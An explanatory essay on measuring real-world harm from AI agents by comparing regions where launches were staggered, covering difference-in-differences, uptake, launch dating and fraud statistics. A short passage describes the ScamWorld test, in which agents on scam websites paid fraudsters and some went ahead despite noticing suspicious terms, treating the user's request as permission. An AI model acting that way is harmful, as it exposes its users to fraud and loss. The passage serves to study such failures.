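# Using Staggered Regional Launches of AI Agents to Measure Real-World Harm

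## What a staggered launch can reveal about harm

In a staggered launch, a company releases a product in different regions on different dates. A region is a country, state or bloc in which the company switches access on or off as a unit. Companies now release some AI agents this way. These are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing, buying or sending email. While one region has an agent and a similar region still lacks it, researchers can compare the two to estimate the agent's effect on fraud, costly errors and people's welfare. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured harm from an AI agent in this way. The comparison is easy to run, but it can easily mislead because regions differ in much besides the launch date. Researchers therefore need to establish when they can attribute a difference in harm between regions to the agent.

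### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Muse, a consumer agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026 and in the United Kingdom that November, is a convenient example. A user describes a task to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can then open a browser, fill out forms, book travel, send email, negotiate and pay, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a chatbot can help someone draft a reply to a colleague, while an agent could in theory receive the colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

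Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition yet. For measuring harm, the important step is the last one, when the agent takes the action itself. Bad advice from a chatbot does no harm until somebody follows it, but an agent that completes purchases can quickly complete the wrong one with a saved card, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out.

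Developers build checks into their agents. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. In the British version, each purchase needs a separate approval even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). How much protection this gives depends on the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Meta's executives said people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex.

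### Why tests, incident lists and before-and-after counts fall short

The harm an agent adds is the difference between what happened to the people who had it and what would have happened to them over the same months without it. People lost money to fraudsters and ordered the wrong things before agents existed, so some of what goes wrong for an agent's users would have gone wrong anyway. The difference can also be negative if the agent is harder to fool than its user. Researchers call the unobserved outcome without the agent the counterfactual, and the usual kinds of evidence about agents lack it.

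Laboratory tests are the most precise of these. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early one, of a browsing agent released that January. OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors. A user could have undone eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%. In OpenAI's tests, a later version asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that called for it, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test set.

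A much newer test, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deals with fraud directly. It gave agents based on six models ordinary errands, such as booking a rental, on 363 rebuilt scam websites, most of them based on pages that victims and authorities had reported. Depending on the model, the agents made the payment, or took whatever other final step the fraudster wanted, in 11% to 35% of cases. Some noted the suspicious terms but went ahead, treating the user's request as permission.

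These rates cannot be turned into an amount of added fraud. Each run began with the agent already on the scam site, so the test leaves out how often an agent would arrive there, and it leaves out what the user would have done alone. The extra fraud per user is

(scam sites the agent reaches × share on which it pays) − (scam sites the user would have reached × share on which the user would have paid),

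and Wu and colleagues measured one of the four terms. Suppose that an agent pays on 20% of the scam sites it reaches and that its user would have paid on 30%. The agent then reduces fraud if it reaches as many such sites as the user would have, and increases fraud if it reaches twice as many. Even the measured term may differ outside the laboratory. Many real scams show themselves only after payment, when the goods fail to arrive, and for about half of the sites the researchers had to add a visible sign of the fraud so that the agent had something to detect. Where no such sign exists, agents may well pay more often.

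Incident lists, by contrast, record real events, but nobody knows what share of all events they make up. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, has "None found" under known incidents in its entry *ChatGPT Agent*, which could mean there was no harm or plenty of harm that nobody wrote up. The AI Incident Database, a large public collection, relies on press reports, almost all in English. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 analysis of the database, warns that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

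*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates a raw incident count into three factors: how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per use. Its example, which concerns chatbots rather than agents, shows how misleading a raw count can be. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries covering two cases for 2024, and 12 entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. Nearly all of the increase came from the other six, which were reports of safety tests and composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They propose estimating harm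 and use separately and comparing the trends. This would be a clear improvement, but it yields a rate of harm per use, and some of that harm might have occurred without the AI system.

A before-and-after count at least covers a whole population, but it treats every change after the launch as an effect of the launch. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which many states opened to more adults in 2014. In those states, deaths among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 per 100,000 between 2013 and 2014, and a before-and-after count would attribute that rise to the expansion. But deaths rose by 6.3 per 100,000 in states that had not expanded Medicaid, so the expansion states did better by 2.6. Comparing the two groups in 2014 alone would have overstated the benefit,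 because the expansion states had 56.2 fewer deaths per 100,000 that year but had already had 53.7 fewer the year before. The paper presents these figures as a teaching example, and the estimate of 2.6 fewer deaths is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.5.

Comparing people who use an agent with people who do not can mislead, because users select themselves. Someone who lets an agent do their shopping probably already buys more online, and so would encounter more fraud even without the agent. Studies of the agents themselves face a similar problem. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) uses the cohort design from epidemiology to relate agents' behaviour to bad outcomes over their working lives, but acknowledges that unmeasured confounding, meaning unrecorded differences between the groups, cannot be ruled out. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) is closer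 to the design discussed here. It compares software projects that adopted coding agents with matched projects that did not, month by month, before and after adoption. But its outcome is code quality, and each project decided whether and when to adopt.

### Natural experiments and the two-region calculation

In a regional launch, where a person lives and the company's schedule determine whether that person can use the agent in a given month, rather than the person's own choice. This makes the launch a natural experiment, a study in which circumstances outside the researchers' control determine who is exposed to something. It falls short of a randomised trial, in which chance alone would assign access, because the company picks its regions for its own reasons.

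The standard way to analyse such a launch is difference-in-differences, which Baker and colleagues trace to the 1840s and describe as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The researcher takes the change in the region that has the agent and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison region that does not have it yet. The following figures are invented.

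| Fraud reports per 100,000 adults a month (invented) | Launched region | Comparison region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| After the launch | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Change | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Monthly reports per 100,000 adults rose by 6 in the launched region. They rose by 3 in the comparison region, where no agent was available, perhaps because of a holiday shopping season in both regions. The estimated effect of the launch is therefore 6 − 3 = 3 extra reports per 100,000 adults a month, or 300 a month in a region of ten million adults. Comparing the launched region before and after the launch would have doubled that estimate. Comparing the two regions only after the launch would have given 13 per 100,000, but a difference of 10 already existed before the launch.

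The calculation assumes that without the agent, reports in the launched region would have risen from 40 to 43, and it attributes the remaining 3 reports to the launch. This counterfactual is correct if outcomes in both regions would have changed by the same amount without the launch, an assumption called parallel trends. The regions can have different levels, so a steady gap of 10 reports does not bias the estimate. Anything other than the launch that changes reports in only one region does. For example, if a gang had begun a wave of text-message scams in the launched region in the same month and this had produced 3 extra reports, the table would look the same even though the agent had caused no extra reports.

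Researchers cannot test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened in the launch region without the launch. They can only collect indirect evidence for it, and a natural experiment does not guarantee that it holds. Baker and colleagues emphasise that the assumption may fail when somebody chooses who gets the treatment. A company makes that choice when it decides where to launch. If it holds an agent back from a country because fraud there is climbing, fraud in that country will rise faster than it would have in the launch region without the agent. Subtracting that rise makes the agent's harm look smaller than it is.

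The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In the invented example, reports in the comparison region rose by 3, or 10%. If reports in the launched region would also have risen by 10% without the agent, they would have gone from 40 to 44 instead of 43, and the estimate falls from 3 extra reports to 2. Both versions of the assumption sound reasonable, and the four numbers in the example aren't enough to tell which is true. A researcher needs a reason for choosing one, preferably written down before seeing the results.

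### The effect of access and the effect on users

The 3 extra reports are an average over all adults in the launched region, including the many who never opened the agent. This average is the effect of access, meaning the average effect of having the agent available on everyone in a region, whether or not they use it. A launch date can reveal this effect because the launch changes who may use the agent, while each person decides whether to use it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a writing tool that the petition site Change.org launched in some countries before others. It also defines its intervention as access to the tool rather than use of it.

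A regulator deciding whether to allow a launch may want exactly this number. Someone deciding whether to use the agent wants a different one, the average effect on users. Uptake, the share of people with access who use the agent, connects the two. The effect of access is a weighted average over users and non-users:

effect of access = uptake × average effect on users + (1 − uptake) × average effect on non-users.

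If the launch does nothing to non-users, the second term is zero, and what remains is

effect of access = uptake × average effect on users.

With an uptake of 5%, the 3 extra reports per 100,000 adults correspond to 3 / 0.05 = 60 extra reports per 100,000 users a month. That is a large effect, since the region had 40 reports per 100,000 adults before the launch. With an uptake of 1%, the figure would be 300, which is high enough to be a reason to doubt the original estimate of 3. A serious harm to users can therefore be hard to see in regional statistics when few people use the agent.

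For wrong purchases, the condition about non-users is often plausible, since the person whose agent orders the wrong item usually pays for it. It is less plausible for fraud, because the user may be the fraudster and the victim may never have used an agent. OpenAI explicitly forbade people to use Operator to defraud or scam others, and its definition of a harmful mistake covered harm to the user "or others". Suppose that 2 of the 3 extra reports come from victims who don't use agents and only 1 comes from users. The effect on users is then 1 / 0.05 = 20 extra reports per 100,000, and a researcher who divided all 3 by uptake would overstate it threefold. If banks instead respond to the launch by tightening their checks on all online payments, non-users become safer, and the same division understates the harm to users.

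In both cases the estimate of the effect of access is still correct as a total for the region, provided that the consequences of access stay inside the region. But fraudsters may also use the agent against people in the comparison region. Reports would then rise there too, and subtracting that increase would remove part of the harm the study is meant to measure.

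## Choosing a launch and dating access in each region

The two-region calculation needs a period in which people in one region could use an agent and people in a similar region could not, so a researcher has to date access in each region separately. The company's own pages are the best place to start. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) dates the American launch of Operator to 23 January 2025, for Pro subscribers only. Companies usually document later launches less thoroughly. OpenAI announced Operator's launch in the EU and neighbouring countries with one sentence on X, which LatestLY's *OpenAI Operator Now Available in EU, Switzerland, Iceland and More Regions* (2025) reproduced. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) dates the launch to 21 February in a long list of countries and 13 March in the EU and its neighbours.

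### When and where access began

ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, is much harder to date. On 17 July, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it was still working on access for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A week later, OpenAI declared the rollout complete. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) then reported that Europeans had the agent too, but The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) reported that the EEA and Switzerland were still waiting. OpenAI's release notes for the agent date access by subscription plan and give no date for Europe. Before using this launch, a researcher would need archived copies of OpenAI's help pages or dated posts from European subscribers.

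Reports on the expansion of Gemini Spark, Google's agent, agree on the regions but not on the start date. In *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you*, Gangwar (2026) reported on 16 July that Google was opening Spark to subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, wherever it offers its Gemini apps, except in the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. In *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, Sharma (2026) reported on 24 July that the same expansion was starting that day. It covered more than 160 countries, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*.

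The launch dates for Muse are firmer. Vegvari (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, dates the American launch to 8 September 2026, links to an 18 September report of the Canadian launch, and gives only November for the British one. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December. The app was already in some European app stores, but Vegvari described the launch as unannounced that same day, so using 7 December as the start of EU access probably introduces only a small error.

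The boundaries of a region need as much care as the dates, because they can differ between products. Norway and Switzerland waited for Operator together with the EU, but the delay of Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, does not cover them. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) defines the EU as its 27 member states. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* adds that China won't get Siri AI at all. Inside the EU, access depends on the device, because Apple planned to offer Siri AI there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. Press summaries can get these details wrong. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, lists Apple Watch users among those who would get it, but according to Apple's notice they won't, because Siri AI on the watch requires an iPhone that also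 has it.

The start date for Siri AI elsewhere is approximate. Apple released its new software on 14 September 2026, according to its newsroom archive, but not every feature necessarily launched that day. The last product in the table, dots, is a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date to 29 September.

| Agent | Access began | Region | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
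| Operator ($200 plan) | 23 January 2025 | United States | OpenAI |
| | 21 February 2025 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and others | The Decoder |
| | 13 March 2025 | EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland | LatestLY |
| ChatGPT agent (paid plans) | 17 to 24 July 2025 | OpenAI's markets outside the EEA and Switzerland | OpenAI, BGR |
| | Disputed | EEA, Switzerland | BGR, The Bridge Chronicle |
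| Gemini Spark (Ultra plan) | 16 to 24 July 2026 | More than 160 countries, without the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria | Gangwar, Sharma, Constantin |
| Muse (free and paid) | 8 September 2026 | United States | Vegvari |
| | 18 September 2026 | Canada | Vegvari |
| | November 2026 | United Kingdom | Vegvari |
| | 7 December 2026 | EU | Meta |
| Siri AI (iPhone and iPad) | About 14 September 2026 | Outside the EU and China | Apple, Engadget |
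| dots (Pro plan) | From 29 September 2026, gradually | OpenAI's markets outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | OpenAI |

### Five tests of a usable launch

Most of these gaps would make poor natural experiments. A gap has to be long enough for people to start using the agent, for something to go wrong, and for a record of it to appear. Monthly outcome data can leave even less usable time. Operator reached the EU 49 days after the United States, but February 2025 was the only whole calendar month in between. Daily or weekly data make better use of a short gap.

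Nearly everyone in a region should also get access on the same day. OpenAI is releasing dots gradually, so only OpenAI knows what share of subscribers had them on a given date. ChatGPT agent was meant to reach Plus and Team subscribers within days of the launch, but BGR reports that demand from Pro subscribers delayed it. If the gap between regional launches is long enough, a researcher can leave out the days when only some subscribers had access. Counting them as days without access would usually make the harm look smaller.

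The third test is whether enough people use the agent for its harm to be detectable. In the earlier invented example, 5% of a region's ten million adults used the agent, which added 300 fraud reports a month to the 4,300 the region would otherwise have had. If only 0.1% had used it, the same harm per user would have added 6 reports a month, too few to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation.

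Features and prices should match across regions, but those of Google's Gemini Spark did not. Mehrotra (2026), in *Gemini Spark is no longer restricted to Google's priciest Ultra tier*, reports that Google opened Spark to Americans on the $20 Pro plan first, with other countries to follow. In September, Google added web errands for subscribers in the United States only. Comparing the United States with Canada in that period would measure the effect of having a cheaper, more capable version of Spark rather than the effect of having Spark at all. If a study pools launches of different versions, its average also describes a product that no region had.

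A trial before the official launch gives some people early access to the agent. According to Apple's notice, developers in the EU would be unable to test Siri AI on the new iPhone software, which implies that developers elsewhere could try it before the public release. A few developers would hardly change a country's fraud figures, but a predecessor product can give many more people an agent before the launch date. By July 2025, Pro subscribers in Europe had been using Operator for four months. ChatGPT agent was an upgrade for them, so comparing them with American Pro subscribers would measure only the difference between an older agent and a newer one. For Plus subscribers it was a first agent, although OpenAI limited them to 40 messages a month.

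### Operator and Muse as candidates

Operator does well on dates and price, because its three waves have known days and subscribers needed the same $200 plan everywhere. But few people can have used it. OpenAI called it a research preview and wrote that it was "starting small". Operator's design also made it less likely to cause some of the harm at issue, since it handed control to the user for payment details and OpenAI had trained it to decline banking transactions. A real effect from so few users over seven weeks would almost certainly be undetectable in national fraud statistics. OpenAI would have a better chance of detecting it by comparing its Pro subscribers across regions, because uptake within that group may have been high, but an outside researcher with only regional totals could not make that comparison.

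Muse is the better candidate. The EU waited 90 days for it, almost twice as long as for Operator, and the gap includes all of October and November 2026. Muse has a free tier as well as subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. Meta also built Muse to make purchases through Link, a Stripe payment service that creates a single-use card for the agent. All this makes a measurable effect more plausible, though uptake is still uncertain. The Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes Muse as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, and notes that agents were not yet widely used.

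It is unclear whether Muse has the same features in the EU as in the US. GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) reports that adults in the EU can use Muse on iOS, Android and the web, as Americans can. But when the app appeared in European stores, Meta had not yet confirmed subscription prices there, or whether Muse would work inside WhatsApp throughout the EU. A researcher should also check where Link's purchase protections apply. In the American version they cover lost or damaged items and free returns, so the same mistaken purchase could cost a user less in one country than in another.

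A more serious problem is that other agents arrived in the same weeks. On 9 September, the day after Muse's launch, Constantin reported that Spark would handle web errands for Americans. Apple's new software, probably including Siri AI, followed on the 14th, and dots followed on the 29th. Consumers in the EU had none of these on their phones. Comparing the United States with the EU that autumn would therefore estimate the combined effect of up to four products, without showing how much of it came from Muse.

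Comparing Canada with the UK avoids much of this. Neither country had Spark's web errands, and Apple's delay applies to neither. Canadians on the Ultra plan could already use Spark in July, but a steady difference between the countries cancels out when their changes over time are compared. Canadians on OpenAI's Pro plan could get dots while Britons on that plan could not, but the plan costs at least $100 a month. The gap between launches is shorter, at six to ten weeks depending on the day of the British launch, and October is the only whole month in that gap. Canada also has far fewer people than the United States. These drawbacks would still be acceptable for a study of Muse alone, because a larger sample would not separate Muse's effects from those of the other three products.

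Siri AI may in time offer a better natural experiment than either. Apple builds it into the phone's software, its delay in the EU has no end date, and the boundary runs between neighbours such as Norway and Sweden. But many Europeans with iPhones also own Macs, where they can use Siri AI, and this could spoil the experiment. It could also fail if Siri AI rarely acts on a user's behalf. The features that Apple's notice names are mostly for writing, images and revisiting conversations, so a researcher would first have to find out how often Siri AI does so.

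### Why launch order is not random

No agent in the table reached Europe before the United States, so in a study that pools these launches, the United States would always be in the group with access. Anything peculiar to the United States in those months would look like an effect of the agents, and adding more launches in the same order would not average it out. Whether the order biases an estimate depends largely on why the other regions had to wait.

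*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The paper used public sources to judge the main cause of each of 68 cases. It attributed 56 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, especially as it applies to training with personal data. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

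The researchers call these attributions tentative. Public sources include the companies' own explanations, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. Euronews (2026) went further than the study and attributed the whole 11% to data protection rules. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the dataset ends.

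A region with a delay in this dataset may still have had some access. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that ranked highest in capability at the time. But developers in the EU could use the model through its API from the first day and build it into their own products.

The study also counts models rather than agents, which are products that companies build on models. Delays to models became rarer over the years, and the researchers found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. But later that year Google kept Spark out of both, OpenAI withheld dots from Pro subscribers in both, and Apple kept Siri AI off EU iPhones. Dots run on a model called GPT-6 Astra, and by 9 October OpenAI was offering Pro subscribers in all its supported regions another feature that worked with the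 same model. A researcher looking for gaps between regions should therefore search for products, since a list of model releases would miss most of the recent gaps.

Apple's case shows that the reason for a launch decision can be hard to establish even when both sides speak publicly. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law, requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. According to Apple, EU regulators interpreted this to mean that the company must let any virtual assistant reach users' private data and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple proposed an intermediary that would give rival assistants safer access, and a plan to launch Siri AI while phasing in that intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

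The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products, so the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). In a longer transcript, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, he added that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The blog treats this exemption as Apple's 18-month plan, so the two sides seem to be describing the same proposal.

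Who is right matters little for measuring harm, because both accounts trace the delay to a dispute over access for rival assistants, which has no obvious connection with how quickly fraud was rising or falling in the EU. This makes the comparison much more reliable than if the delay had been a response to rising fraud. For Spark, Google has given no reason. For Muse, Vegvari reports only that the Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it of the coming launch. Without a known reason, a researcher can't rule out that the company chose its regions with fraud or shopping habits in mind.

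### Withdrawals as launches in reverse

A company can also withdraw an agent from a region. If the agent was causing harm, harm should then fall there relative to regions that keep access. In 2023, for example, Italy banned ChatGPT while neighbouring countries kept it. A withdrawal can be easier to study than a launch, because people have already adopted the product and all of them lose it at once. But harm can continue after access ends. A fraudster who obtained card details through an agent can still use them afterwards, and victims may report a fraud weeks later.

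A withdrawal helps measure harm only if some region keeps access. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent now lists the product as no longer available and directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. If a company retires a product everywhere at once, there is no comparison region, and if the successor does the same tasks, users lose very little.

The same problem probably affects the best-known withdrawal of 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models: Fable, which was widely available, and Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. GovAI's statement that Anthropic pulled the models suggests that everyone lost access, including Americans,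 even though export controls normally restrict foreigners. If so, the United States can't serve as a comparison region, and only a before-and-after count is possible.

Anthropic's notices to customers in each country should show who lost access. Even if some country kept it, 19 days is a short gap, and Fable and Mythos are models, not agents. An agent that could switch to an older Anthropic model would have kept working, so its users would have lost some of its ability but not the agent itself.

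## Choosing what to count as fraud, error and loss of welfare

Comparing Canada with the UK can reveal harm from Muse only if both countries record that harm and neither changes its recording methods during the autumn. Where to look for the records depends on how the harm happens.

### Three routes to harm

A fraudster can deceive an agent acting for a user, for example with fake websites, as happened in the *ScamWorld* test. The user loses money, and the loss enters the records if the user notices it and reports it to the card issuer, the police or a consumer agency.

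An agent can also make a harmful mistake without anyone tricking it, such as booking a flight for the wrong day. The harm usually falls on the user, though an email to the wrong recipient can hurt other people too. Nobody has committed a crime, so fraud statistics leave these cases out. Any trace of them will be in refunds, cancellations and complaints to shops.

Finally, an offender can use an agent against other people, for instance to keep up conversations with hundreds of possible victims. The victims report the fraud where they live, even if the agent isn't available there.

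Each route by which agents affect fraud needs its own outcome measure, because a launch can reduce losses through one route and increase them through another. Losses to fake shops will fall if agents recognise those shops better than their users do, but losses to romance scams will rise if offenders use the same agents to run them. Total fraud might then hardly change, and a study that measured only the total would miss both effects.

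### What official fraud figures contain

The United States has no single count of fraud. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from the government's audit office, found that at least 13 federal agencies deal with scams, largely independently. Two of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FBI, publish the best-known figures. The FTC's Consumer Sentinel database combines reports from nearly 180 data sources, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FBI collects complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that Consumer Sentinel and IC3 reports overlap, so a researcher cannot add their totals together.

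In Europe, banks and other payment firms supply much of the data. The trade body UK Finance collects figures from its members, while the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish a joint report based on data that payment firms report to national regulators. Australia's Scamwatch and the Singapore Police Force rely on reports from the public.

| Series | What it counts | How often figures appear |
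|---|---|---|
| FTC Consumer Sentinel | Reports of consumer scams, many without a loss | Yearly, with quarterly figures online |
| FBI IC3 | Complaints about internet crime, by state | Yearly |
| UK Finance | Fraudulent payments that its members record | Yearly, with a half-year update |
| EBA and ECB | Fraudulent payments in the EEA, by country | Half-yearly figures, about a year late |
| Scamwatch | Scam reports from the Australian public | Monthly |
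| Singapore Police Force | Scam cases that victims report to the police | Half-yearly |

Most of these are too coarse for studying the Muse launches. IC3's total for 2026 will combine eight months without Muse and almost four months with it. A study of the six to ten weeks between the Canadian and British launches would need monthly or weekly figures, which a researcher would have to request.

The figures for each country should also come from the same kind of source. Canada's Anti-Fraud Centre takes reports from the public, while UK Finance's figures come from bank records. News coverage of a scam can prompt more victims to report it without changing what banks record, which would change the gap between the two figures for reasons unrelated to the agent. It would be better to compare reports from the public in both countries.

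Agents also blur a distinction used in bank fraud figures. UK Finance separates unauthorised fraud, in which someone pays without the account holder's permission, from authorised fraud, in which a victim is tricked into making a bank transfer. An agent's card payment to a fake shop fits neither category neatly, because the user allowed the agent to shop but didn't choose that shop. Banks in two countries may classify the same kind of case differently, or change how they classify it as such cases become common.

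A series can also change because its data sources change. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that the database gained 70 data sources in 2025. Over the same year, the number of fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Some of that increase may have come from the new sources, so a researcher should ask for a version restricted to sources that contributed throughout the period.

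### Counts, losses and labels

Even with a stable series, the measured change in fraud can depend on which column a researcher uses. For 2024, the FTC reported that the number of fraud reports was stable while losses rose 25%. The share of reports that involved a loss rose from 27% to 38%, so the number of people reporting a loss rose by about 41%.

Total losses are especially erratic because a few huge cases can dominate them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 2,175 cryptocurrency complaints in Oregon, with losses of $546 million, and 4,589 in neighbouring Washington, with losses of $263 million. The average loss was about $251,000 in Oregon and $57,000 in Washington, probably because of a handful of enormous cases in Oregon. If an agent had launched there that year, a researcher comparing losses could easily have attributed those cases to the agent.

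Broad totals also obscure the kinds of fraud that a shopping agent is most likely to affect. People reported $20.9 billion in losses to IC3 in 2025, including $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $503 million from non-payment and non-delivery, the category closest to fake shops. If a launch had doubled the non-payment and non-delivery losses, the total would have risen by only 2.4%, in a year when it rose by 26%. For the deceived-agent route, the number of non-delivery complaints is a much better outcome to measure than total losses.

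The FBI introduced an "AI Related" label in 2025 and applied it to 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. The label doesn't identify agents, and its examples are mostly of offenders using AI, such as cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities. It also depends on what victims notice. AI-related complaints made up $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses, and the FBI concludes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment scams did not use AI. The counts are approximate, since the report gives 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency in one table and 8,712 in another. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so it provides no baseline for Operator's launch in January 2025.

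The comparison needs the total number of fake-shop cases in each region, with or without an agent. Labeling the cases that involved an agent would help less, because some of those victims would have been defrauded anyway. Suppose 500 people in a launched region lose money to fake shops through their agents, and 400 of them would have fallen for such shops on their own. Then 500 cases would carry the label, but the launch would have added only 100.

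### When more reporting looks like more fraud

The number of reports is the number of frauds multiplied by the share that victims report. If a region has 100,000 frauds in each of two years and the share reported rises from 10% to 12%, reports increase by 20%, from 10,000 to 12,000, although fraud did not increase.

Small changes in the share of victims who report matter more when few come forward. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) cites a belief among law enforcement agencies that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If that share rose from 2% to 3%, reports would increase by half even if the number of victims stayed the same.

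In the invented two-region example, the calculation attributed 3 of the launched region's 46 reports per 100,000 adults to the agent. If victims had been reporting 10% of frauds, the 43 reports expected without the agent would represent 430 frauds. If the reporting share rose to 10.7%, the same 430 frauds would produce 46 reports. The whole estimated effect could therefore come from fewer than one in a hundred victims reporting a fraud they would otherwise have left unreported.

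A launch can change how much fraud people report without changing how much occurs. An agent that fills out forms can make it easier for its user to file a fraud complaint, and news about the agent may make people check their card statements. Either effect would make a harmless agent look harmful. The data could also understate fraud if users leave their statements to the agent and notice fraud later.

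Low reporting causes less bias if the share of frauds reported stays constant, but it can still distort a comparison of absolute changes. Suppose victims report 10% of frauds in the launched region and 5% in the comparison region, and a new scam adds 30 frauds per 100,000 adults in both. Reports per 100,000 adults rise by 3 in the launched region and 1.5 in the comparison region, creating a false effect of 1.5. Percentage changes avoid this distortion because a constant reporting share cancels when a researcher divides reports after the launch by reports before it. This is a good reason to assume parallel trends in percentage terms, provided the underlying frauds would have grown by the same percentage in both regions without the launch.

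Published estimates of unreported fraud cannot correct for a change in reporting. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true losses for 2025 at over seven times those in the FBI's data. Its figures for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud, $80.7 billion and $6.3 billion, are also about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to use one multiplier throughout. Multiplying both regions' figures by the same number would make any false effect from a change in reporting seven times as large.

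A better check is to survey a random sample of adults about whether they lost money to fraud, including losses they didn't report. If reports rise but the share of adults who say they lost money doesn't, people have probably become more likely to report fraud. The size of the losses is another clue. If the additional reports are mostly about small amounts, people may have begun to report cases they used to ignore.

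### Counting errors

Errors that a user can quickly undo, like most of those in OpenAI's test of Operator, may leave no record outside the product, so every public measure of error mainly captures the more serious ones.

Refunds are common and appear quickly, but they include purchases that people changed their minds about. They also depend on the terms of sale. Link's free returns for American Muse users, for example, could raise refunds even if mistakes did not increase. Chargebacks, in which a buyer's bank reverses a card payment after a dispute, suggest more serious trouble. But they can take months, and they include disputes over faulty goods and forgotten purchases as well as fraud, so a researcher would need the reason the bank recorded for each one.

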